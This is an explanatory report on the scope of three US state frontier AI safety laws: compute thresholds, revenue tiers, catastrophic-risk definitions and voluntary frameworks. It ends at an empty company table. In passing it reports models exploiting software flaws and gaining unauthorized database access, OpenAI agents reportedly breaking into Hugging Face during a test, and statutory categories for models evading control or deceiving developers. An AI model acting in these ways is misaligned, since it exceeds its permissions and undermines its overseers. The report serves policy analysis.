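# Scope of State AI Safety Laws: Which Developers Are Covered and How Voluntary Frameworks Relate to Mandated Audits

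## The three state laws and the company promises that preceded them

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. California's has been in force since January 1, 2026, and the other two take effect on January 1, 2027. Their wording is largely the same. Each law covers only a handful of companies and mainly requires them to publish a document, called a frontier AI framework, describing how they guard against disasters their models might cause. The companies must then follow their frameworks. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit, starting in 2028. Congress has not passed an equivalent law.

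The three state laws concern the models behind general-purpose chatbots and coding agents. To make one, a company trains a neural network on vast amounts of text, code and images, using thousands of specialized chips to adjust the network's internal numbers (its weights) until it predicts the data well. The result is a foundation model, a single system that can draft a contract, debug a program or explain a chemical reaction, and that other firms can adapt for their own products. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) reserves the term "frontier model" for the most capable foundation models. Because computing is easier to measure than capability, all three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates had more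 than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer, and most of the duties fall on that smaller group.

These laws address rare events so severe that nobody would want to learn from the first case. They leave to other rules the frequent and fairly small harms that people mostly complain about in AI, such as a biased hiring tool or a wrong medical answer, where regulators can learn from one case before the next. The legislative findings in California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), list AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as risks from both malicious use and malfunction. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about how likely such events are, but argue that policy should draw on modeling, testing and the history of other technologies as well as on harms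 that have already happened.

That argument has since become easier to make. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how California is implementing its law, cites models that have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. A very large cyberattack would require this skill, though finding a flaw is not itself a catastrophe.

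### What the statutes mean by catastrophic risk

All three laws use the same definition. A catastrophic risk has to be "foreseeable and material", and it has to come from what a frontier developer does with a frontier model, whether developing, storing, using or deploying it. The danger is that this activity will contribute materially to either of two outcomes: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion worth of property damaged or lost. The harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing one of the following:

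- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The harm must meet the size threshold and also involve one of the three kinds of conduct. Summaries sometimes omit this joint requirement. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for instance, lists the casualty figure and the three kinds of conduct as if any one were enough.

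Read literally, the definition is narrower than one would expect from its headline numbers. If a model helps 10,000 separate fraudsters steal $200,000 each, the total is $2 billion, but no single incident comes near the threshold. The definition covers a model's help to a human wrongdoer only for weapons; for cyberattacks, the model has to be acting without meaningful oversight. So if a criminal gang shuts down a hospital network by directing a model step by step, the attack seems to fall outside the definition, unless the model also evaded its user's or developer's control. None of the statutes defines "meaningful", which could matter a good deal now that people hand long tasks to AI agents and check on them only occasionally.

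Several exclusions narrow the definition of catastrophic risk further. A risk does not count if it comes from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so a model that repeats a textbook passage on toxins does not create a catastrophic risk. Lawful activity of the federal government is also excluded, as is harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. California and New York also exclude loss of equity value, as does the engrossed text of the Illinois bill. A failure that reduced a company's market value by $5 billion would therefore not meet the damage threshold by itself. However, property includes intangible property, so the destruction of valuable data could count.

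### The promises that came first

Companies made public promises about these risks before any state legislated. In July 2023, seven of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test their models for safety before release, partly with outside experts, to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. Eight more companies joined that September. The commitments were fairly general and carried no penalty of their own.

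The companies' own frameworks were more specific. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each framework works roughly as a set of if-then rules. The company names the abilities it considers dangerous, such as giving a novice real help toward a biological weapon. For each ability, it sets a threshold and describes how it will test for that ability. It then lists the safeguards that must be in place before it releases or continues developing a model that crosses the threshold, and names who inside the company decides. The company writes the framework itself and can rewrite it as long as it is voluntary.

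The Seoul commitments turned this practice into something like an industry norm. On May 21, 2024, at a summit hosted by the British and South Korean governments, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. CSIS puts the later total at 20. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. This goes further than anything in the state laws, none of which specifies when a company must stop. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led an international report on AI safety for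 the summit, welcomed the commitments but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", as quoted by Tech Monitor.

California and New York legislators later gave much the same reason for acting. According to the findings in California's law and in New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), major developers had voluntarily made frameworks an industry best practice, but not every developer disclosed enough or did so consistently. The laws made these frameworks compulsory for the largest companies.

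### From SB 1047 to three statutes

California's first attempt was much more demanding. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to have safeguards in place before they began training a large model, including the ability to shut it down completely. It would also have required annual independent audits and set fines based on the cost of the computing, up to 10% of that cost for a first violation. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) notes that the bill would also have imposed duties on the firms that supply computing power and created a state Board of Frontier Models.

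Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that one reason was his concern that a bill aimed only at large and expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security". Newsom also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system made critical decisions or was used in a high-risk setting.

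Instead, Newsom asked three academics and policy scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study. The resulting California Report on Frontier AI Policy (Bommasani et al., June 17, 2025) endorses no particular bill. Under its central "trust but verify" approach, companies, which have most of the expertise, would design their own safety practices but would have to publish what they do, and there would be independent ways to check it. The report recommends measures including whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation of models, and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

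Wiener's next bill, SB 53, set out to apply those principles, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis from the last weeks of the session, lists the concessions its sponsors made to opponents. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Anthropic supported the bill, while two business associations, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed it. The committee called the amended bill "very light-touch" and noted that it sets no particular standards for what companies disclose.

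SB 53 also selects models by size rather than by use, a feature Newsom had criticized in its predecessor. In its findings, the legislature wrote that it wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that their models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

Ziosi and colleagues describe the approach as one that empowers government bodies to verify industry's claims. But with the audit removed, SB 53 itself mostly provides documents that the companies write: frameworks, reports on new models, incident reports, and confidential summaries of the risks from models used internally. The independent checks are whistleblowers, incident reports from the public, and an attorney general who can sue over materially false statements.

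New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished its own law, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December. The original act was stricter than the current one and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced a deal with legislators to revise the act. The revision, which she signed on March 27, 2026, replaced the act's main text with one that closely follows California's and removed the ban on deployment. It also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their earlier level,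 according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. By then the Trump administration had set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Before signing, Pritzker said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation", Capitol News Illinois reported. Illinois copied the shared template and restored the independent audit requirement that California's legislators had dropped. New York's legislators had also removed a third-party check of their own after fierce opposition, according to CSIS.

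A "critical safety incident" means actual harm from a catastrophic risk, theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer outside a test in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) |
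| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Publish and follow a framework (large frontier developers) | Yes | Yes | From January 1, 2028 |
| Transparency report with each new or substantially modified model (all frontier developers) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
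| Independent audit (large frontier developers) | No | No | Yearly, from January 1, 2028 |
| Disclosure statement filed with the state (large frontier developers) | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
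| Who sues over violations | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

The New York column is the most likely to differ from other sources, because many summaries describe the RAISE Act as it stood before the amendment. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), written months after the amendment, still gives New York a threshold of 100 casualties and a separate test of $100 million in computing costs, neither of which is in the amended text.

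The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires transparency reports starting in 2027, and a large developer's report must summarize the risk assessments it carried out under its framework. But the act does not require a framework until 2028. The gap probably matters little in practice, since a company of that size will usually have had to publish a framework in California already.

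## Which models count: the computing threshold

All three laws use the same wording to define a frontier model as a foundation model that passes a computing threshold of 10^26 operations, or 100 trillion trillion simple calculations. Neither part of the definition measures how dangerous the model is or depends on whether anyone outside the company has used it.

A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Any general-purpose chatbot meets this definition, but specialized systems might not. If a laboratory used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model purely on DNA and protein sequences, it could argue that the data and output are too narrow for the laws to apply, even though biological weapons are among the dangers listed in the laws. This gap is probably hypothetical for now, since biology models have generally used far less computing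 than chatbots.

### Counting the operations

Developers train a model in stages. The original run takes most of the computing. Fine-tuning adjusts the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, and in reinforcement learning the model attempts tasks while the training process reinforces the behavior that succeeded. All three laws add together the computing used for the original run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes.

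None of the definitions prescribes a method of counting. The usual estimate for the original run is:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it reads. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. Training then works backward through the network to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more, for a total of six. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models the formula counts only the active parameters.

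Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

This is 4% under the line, so the model is not a frontier model. Now the developer adds reinforcement learning that takes 5 × 10^24 operations:

9.6 × 10^25 + 0.5 × 10^25 = 1.01 × 10^26

The model is now just over the threshold, so it is a frontier model. If the laws counted only the original training run, a developer could stop that run at 9.6 × 10^25 operations and then do any amount of reinforcement learning without the model being covered.

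This close to the threshold, whether the model exceeds it depends on which operations count, and the definitions do not settle that. During reinforcement learning, the model uses about two operations per parameter to generate each token, and training on that token takes about six more. If the developer trains the model once on every token it generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the 5 × 10^24 operations. Without that quarter, the total is 9.975 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. The natural reading of the definitions includes generation, because reinforcement learning requires attempts to learn from.

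Repeated computation creates a larger uncertainty. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and compute them again later, which can raise the true count from six operations per parameter per token to about eight. By that count, the original run alone took 1.28 × 10^26 operations. The statutes refer to the computing that a developer used. Read literally, that includes the repeated work, but the standard formula leaves it out. A company whose count would cross the threshold if raised by a third could therefore argue either that it is covered or that it is not.

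### Distilled, fine-tuned and unreleased models

Distillation means training a small model to imitate a large one, usually on answers that the large one has written. Suppose a company has the 400-billion-parameter model above write 10 trillion tokens, then trains a new 30-billion-parameter model on them. Training the small model takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations and writing the data takes another 8 × 10^24, for a total of less than 10^25, a tenth of the threshold. The total would exceed the threshold only if it included the computing used to train the large model, and the counting rule gives little basis for including it. The rule covers changes to "a preceding foundation model", and a small model trained from scratch is not a changed version of the large one. If the company had instead cut parts out of the large model and retrained the rest, the result would inherit the large model's weights,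 and its count would probably include the original training run.

New York's RAISE Act as first signed also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million, according to the New York State Senate's text. An earlier Senate print set no minimum cost and defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". The 2026 amendment dropped the whole provision, so a small model distilled from scratch now falls outside all three laws, however capable it is. If its maker also trained the large model, the maker is still a frontier developer but does not have to produce a transparency report for the small one.

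Fine-tuning someone else's model is a harder case. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and alter them. A startup might download such an open-weight model, originally trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and train it further on a billion tokens of legal documents. If the model has 400 billion active parameters, the extra training takes 2.4 × 10^21 operations, about one forty-thousandth of the threshold. The altered model took well over 10^26 operations in total, but the original developer performed nearly all of them.

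In California and New York, the startup is almost certainly not a frontier developer. California's definition, as reproduced by AGORA, requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to exceed the threshold, and the New York State Senate's amended text uses the same words. The enrolled act from the Illinois General Assembly is less clear. It covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for one, but it does not specify whose computing power, and the specifications include the computing used in the original training run.

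For two days, the Illinois bill had text on exactly this point. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed Senate Amendment 2, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), on May 19. It contained two sentences on the subject:

- A person who originally trained a frontier model was not a frontier developer "when an unaffiliated person creates a modified or derivative version of that model".
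- An unaffiliated person who made such a version was a frontier developer if that person met the definition "with respect to that modified or derivative version".

On May 21 Edly-Allen filed Senate Amendment 4, another *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), whose only change is to delete both sentences. The Senate adopted both amendments that day and passed the bill 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The two sentences do not appear in the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text, which went to the House, or in the enrolled act, now Public Act 104-0538.

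Amendment 4 does not explain the deletion. Read literally, the first sentence would have freed a developer from its duties as soon as someone else fine-tuned its model, which tends to happen within hours of an open-weight release. That may be why it was removed. The second sentence added very little because it only referred back to the same definition. The deletion is therefore weak evidence that Illinois meant to cover light modifiers. Covering them would make every hobbyist who fine-tunes a large enough open-weight model a frontier developer, which is hard to reconcile with a law aimed at a few large companies, but the act does not explicitly rule this out.

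Other legislators set numerical thresholds for fine-tuning. Under California's *SB 1047*, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model only if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI set a similar proportion. A modifier takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Either rule would exempt the startup.

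The state laws also leave a gap just below the threshold. Suppose one company publishes the 9.6 × 10^25 model, and an unrelated company adds the 5 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning. The finished model is the same as in the worked example, but in California and New York it seems to have no frontier developer, because neither company has itself used more than 10^26 operations.

An unreleased model above the computing threshold is still a frontier model, because the definition depends on training. Its developer does not owe a transparency report until it deploys the model. Deployment means making the model available to a third party, but letting an outside evaluator test it does not count. The framework and the confidential risk summaries still cover a large developer's internal use.

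In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, even if it abandons the run halfway. Illinois also covers a person who "initiates" training, but its definition does not mention intent, so a company that stopped at 5 × 10^25 operations could argue there that no frontier model ever existed.

Finally, a system can gain ability from computing done while it is in use. A model may reason at length before it answers, or a company may run thousands of copies as a team of agents. This computing doesn't count because it isn't training. The 400-billion-parameter model spends about 8 × 10^11 operations on each token it writes, so writing 125 trillion tokens takes another 10^26 operations without changing the model's legal status. If the developer then trains the model on what it wrote, that training does count.

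### How many models are above the line

Most developers keep their computing figures secret, so public counts of models above the threshold are estimates. The best known come from the research group Epoch AI. The first model in its data to pass 10^26 operations was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Extrapolating from past trends, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would pass that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The number of developers is smaller, because one company can release several large models in a year.

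The projection of 30 may well be too high. On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's safe-scaling policy, said that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, some far fewer. These include models that advanced the frontier of AI capability, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish also said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing Anthropic used.

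Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 operations shows one way to make that mistake. Epoch AI inferred the computing used to train Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from benchmark scores, and it marks the Claude 3 Opus figure as low-precision. The method assumes that equally able models took similar amounts of computing, so it will overestimate the computing used by any company that trains more efficiently than its rivals.

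McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" means Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold of 10^26 operations. One model above it is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, but the framework the law requires has to cover only its frontier models, so it may not have to cover several of Anthropic's strongest products.

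Leading open-weight models appear to have used even less computing, at least where developers have published enough to apply the formula. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek-V3, from late 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, comes to about 3.0 × 10^24.

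Those models are now old, and their successors have probably used more computing. But the Chinese models' design limits the computing they need. To train a model with 32 billion active parameters, as Kimi K2 has, a developer would need about 520 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. A successor to DeepSeek-V3 could use ten times as much computing as V3 and still reach only a third of the threshold.

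### The case for counting computing, and the objections

A computing threshold is attractive mainly because a company can apply it before training starts. The company knows how many chips it has reserved and for how long, so it can work out whether a planned model will pass 10^26 operations, even though it cannot yet know what the model will be able to do.

The amount of computing used in training is also related to a model's ability and cost. With a given training method, more computing produces a better model, fairly predictably. If a chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, so no university laboratory or small startup will cross the threshold by accident.

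The most serious objection is that the same ability takes fewer operations as researchers find better methods. If the requirement fell threefold a year, matching a model that needed 10^26 operations in 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2027. McCandlish's disclosure is the best evidence so far that the requirement has fallen at the frontier. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research.

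McCandlish also said that the threshold had kept an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. According to the evaluator METR, OpenAI agents broke into the platform during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. The threshold may not have been the only reason the rules didn't apply. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and the fourth excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it.

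The obvious response is to lower the threshold. Anthropic called 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers' models. McCandlish expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the proposal more credible than the usual company proposal about whom to regulate.

A lower threshold has drawbacks too. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), the Center for Data Innovation warns that a definition that is too broad burdens "relatively benign models". A lower threshold could cover models far behind today's frontier, such as Claude 3 Opus (a 2024 model at 1.6 × 10^25 operations) and the oil company Aramco's Metabrain (1.1 × 10^25), both of which are on Epoch AI's list.

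For years the concern was that thresholds would become too low. An older Epoch AI analysis found two models above 10^23 operations in 2020 and more than 40 released in 2023 alone, and suggested that thresholds might have to rise. The arguments for raising and lowering thresholds are both sound, but they have different aims. Legislators would raise the threshold as computing gets cheaper if they wanted to cover only the newest and largest models, but would have to lower it as methods improve if they wanted to cover every model with a given dangerous ability. California's legislature wanted to track the frontier, so the argument for raising the threshold once seemed to fit its law better. If frontier models are now below 10^26, lowering the threshold would also serve that aim.

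Distillation is a special case of the same problem, because a small model can acquire much of a large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. Defenders of the threshold can reply that someone has to train the large model first, and that the law may cover that company, whose framework should then reveal the danger before any copy exists. This is a fair answer about warning, but a weaker one about safeguards, because a large model's refusals and monitoring do not automatically carry over to a small model that a different company trains and publishes. The clause that New York removed would have dealt with some of these cases.

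Another objection is that a company could understate its training compute and treat itself as outside the law, because none of the three laws lists that figure among the items in a transparency report. The bans on false statements would not obviously help, since they apply only to frontier developers.

Outsiders can estimate how many chips a company owns, and a run of this size would take 100,000 chips about 29 days at the speed assumed above. But a company with several hundred thousand chips also uses them for experiments and for serving customers, and satellite photographs do not show what each chip was used for. An attorney general would need internal records or a whistleblower to find out. The risk of evasion seems modest for large, well-known companies, because many employees know the figures and the duties a company would avoid are fairly light. It is greater for a company that few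 people are watching.

Duties go from none to all when a model's training compute rises from 9.9 × 10^25 operations to 1.01 × 10^26. Any numerical threshold has this effect, and speed limits work despite it. Because later training also counts, a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting one run into two stages. The uncertainty about what to count is harder to justify, because the standard formula and a literal count can differ by a third. A rule on how to count would fix that without changing the threshold.

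### Testing cost or capability instead

Several bills added a price to the operation count, and they combined the two in different ways.

| Bill or law | Main test | Extra rule for derived models |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | Fine-tuned from a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million |
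| RAISE Act, New York, as first signed | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | Distilled from a frontier model, costing more than $5 million |
| SB 3444, Illinois (a separate bill) | More than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million | None in the definition |
| The three current laws | More than 10^26 operations | None |

The earlier version of the New York bill based the cost on average published cloud prices in the United States when training starts, as the developer reasonably assesses them, so owning cheap chips did not lower a company's calculated cost. A cost test also has some appeal for sparing small companies, because legislators with that aim care more about money than about the number of computing operations.

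But when a law requires both tests, falling prices narrow its coverage. In the example above, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. At $1.40 they would cost $97 million, and the law would no longer cover a model slightly over the computing threshold. Illinois SB 3444, a bill that would shield some developers from liability, requires only one of the two tests. At $2 per chip-hour, a model with 8 × 10^25 operations costs $111 million, so it qualifies on cost even though it is below the computing threshold. The current laws leave cost out and use company revenue to spare small firms.

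A capability test would address the danger directly. The law could cover any model that, for example, gives a novice real help with a biological weapon or breaks into well-defended networks unaided. Distilled and efficiently trained models would no longer escape coverage. But nobody knows the result until the model exists, and the result depends on which tests the evaluator chooses and how hard the evaluator tries to bring out the ability. A company unsure whether the law covers it would also have a reason not to test its models thoroughly.

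OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that companies pace their work partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training run. In response, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published the company's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not capture reinforcement learning, where models learn much of their skill at coding and science. A legal threshold based on loss would therefore miss this training, which the states' cumulative computing count includes.

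The most workable alternative is probably to combine a computing threshold with judgments about capability, as the European Union's AI Act does. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The developer can try to rebut that presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities. This approach keeps the early warning that a threshold provides and makes the cutoff less rigid, but it gives officials more discretion. McCandlish takes a similar position, arguing that regulators should consider capability and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a single training run.

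California has a weak procedure for revisiting its computing threshold. Each year its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether companies can tell in advance if the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify coverage. A computing threshold is simple and lets companies predict whether they are covered, but it is hard for outsiders to verify.

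The California Department of Technology accepted public comments until June 1, 2026, six months before Anthropic's disclosure. Its first report is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department can recommend changes to the threshold each year, but making them requires a new statute. SB 1047 would have had a state agency update the bill's definition every year by regulation, and an earlier draft of SB 53 included a power to adjust the law's scope. Amendments replaced that power with the yearly recommendations, according to the California State Assembly's 2025 analysis.

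Legislators may soon have more reason to set the threshold correctly. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, reported that California had unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. When a disclosure law leaves out a capable model, the public loses some information. The omission would be much more serious if the same definition determined which models the state could order a company to shut down.

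## Which companies count: revenue, affiliates and location

A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a model above the computing threshold. Its duties depend on whether it is also a large frontier developer, meaning that it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

Revenue alone doesn't make a company subject to the laws. A supermarket chain with $100 billion in sales and no frontier model of its own has no obligations under them. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that companies that only use, license, host or build on other developers' models aren't covered either. For example, the laws don't apply to a bank that runs its customer service on Anthropic's Claude, or to a cloud provider that only sells access to Claude.

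### What each tier owes

The duties come from the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's enrolled act. Each duty applies in all three states unless the table lists specific states.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
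| Releasing a new or substantially modified model | Publish a transparency report with seven basic items, such as the release date, languages and intended uses | Summarize the catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
| Safety framework | None | Publish one, follow it, review it yearly and justify any material change within 30 days |
| Models used inside the company | None | Send the state a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment, normally every three months |
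| Critical safety incidents | Report them to the state | Nothing further |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Make none about following the framework either |
| Safety staff (California and Illinois) | Do not punish them for reporting serious dangers or violations | Give them an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates |
| State filing (New York and Illinois) | None | File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's costs |
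| Independent audit (Illinois) | None | Commission one every year |

The basic tier requires very little. Its transparency report would fit on one page, and a developer that never releases its model could use it internally for years without publishing that report or sending the state any risk summary. The developer would still have to report critical safety incidents, and it could not make false statements or retaliate against whistleblowers.

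The civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it. Safety staff at a smaller developer in California can still sue over retaliation.

### Who has "trained" a model

California and New York cover a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, so a company that trained one such model in 2026 and only small models afterward is still a frontier developer. Illinois uses the present tense, "trains, or initiates the training of", so a company that finished its only frontier model before the Illinois law took effect could argue that it no longer trains one. A court would probably reject this argument, because the transparency report is due when a developer releases a model, which is usually after training has ended.

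It is less clear how the laws apply when a model is sold. If a laboratory sells the weights of its frontier model to a software company that has trained nothing, the buyer doesn't seem to be a frontier developer, even if it releases the model. If the company buys the whole laboratory instead, the laboratory remains a frontier developer, now with a richer parent company. Legislators in New York and Illinois evidently considered sales, because they require a large frontier developer to renew its disclosure statement when ownership of a model changes, but that rule doesn't make the buyer a frontier developer.

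New York and Illinois also define "person" to include a group of persons "acting in concert". If two companies agree to share a training run and each contributes 6 × 10^25 operations, those states could treat them as one developer that used 1.2 × 10^26. California's act does not itself define "person", so the same arrangement might not be covered there.

### Whose revenue counts, and when

An affiliate is anyone who directly or indirectly controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. None of the three laws defines control. Federal securities rules define an affiliate in nearly the same way, and they define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through shares, a contract or some other means. A court might well borrow that test, which sets no fixed percentage of ownership.

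A laboratory with $80 million in revenue is a large frontier developer if a retailer with $3 billion in revenue owns all of it. If the retailer instead holds 15% of the shares and has no say in management, the retailer's revenue doesn't count. If the laboratory's founder also controls a payments company with $430 million in revenue, the total is $510 million and the laboratory is a large frontier developer. Only revenue is combined, so the fact that the laboratory trained a model doesn't make the payments company a frontier developer.

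Gross revenue means sales before costs. The definition isn't limited to AI products or to sales in the state, so revenue from advertising, groceries or rocket launches counts. Money from investors doesn't count, so a laboratory that raises $5 billion and sells nothing has no revenue for this purpose.

Some accounting questions remain open, such as whether a laboratory's revenue includes the share a reseller keeps. Suppose customers spend $600 million on a laboratory's models through a cloud company's store, and the cloud company keeps 30%. The laboratory's revenue is $600 million if it books the full price, or $420 million if it books only its share. The word "gross" suggests the larger figure, but accounting rules don't always allow a seller to book the full price.

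A developer's status depends on its revenue in the previous year. Suppose a frontier developer with no affiliates has revenue of $450 million in 2027 and $700 million in 2028. Throughout 2028 it owes only the basic duties, because its 2027 revenue determines its status that year. On January 1, 2029, it becomes a large frontier developer and must have a published framework that day, even though its 2028 accounts may not be finished until spring. Only the Illinois audit duty has a grace period, which lasts 90 days, so that duty begins on April 1, 2029. If revenue drops to $400 million in 2029, the company returns to the basic tier on January 1, 2030.

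A delay of up to a year matters more in this industry than in most. Anthropic said its annualized revenue grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion by August. A company growing that fast could have annualized revenue of more than $2 billion before it counted as large under the law.

The definition also leaves unclear when a buyer's revenue starts to count after an acquisition. For example, a company with $2 billion in revenue might buy a small laboratory in March 2029. If the definition covers the previous year's revenue of all current affiliates, the laboratory becomes a large developer in March. If it covers only companies that were already affiliates in the previous year, the laboratory does not become one until January 2030. The first reading fits the definition's purpose better, because the laboratory has a rich parent from the day of the sale.

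### Company by company

The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that the Illinois law covers. Official lists depend on filings that New York and Illinois require starting in January 2027, so the classifications below are estimates. They apply to December 2026, when coverage depends on 2025 revenue.

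| Company | Has it trained a model above 10^26 operations? | More than $500 million with affiliates? | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|
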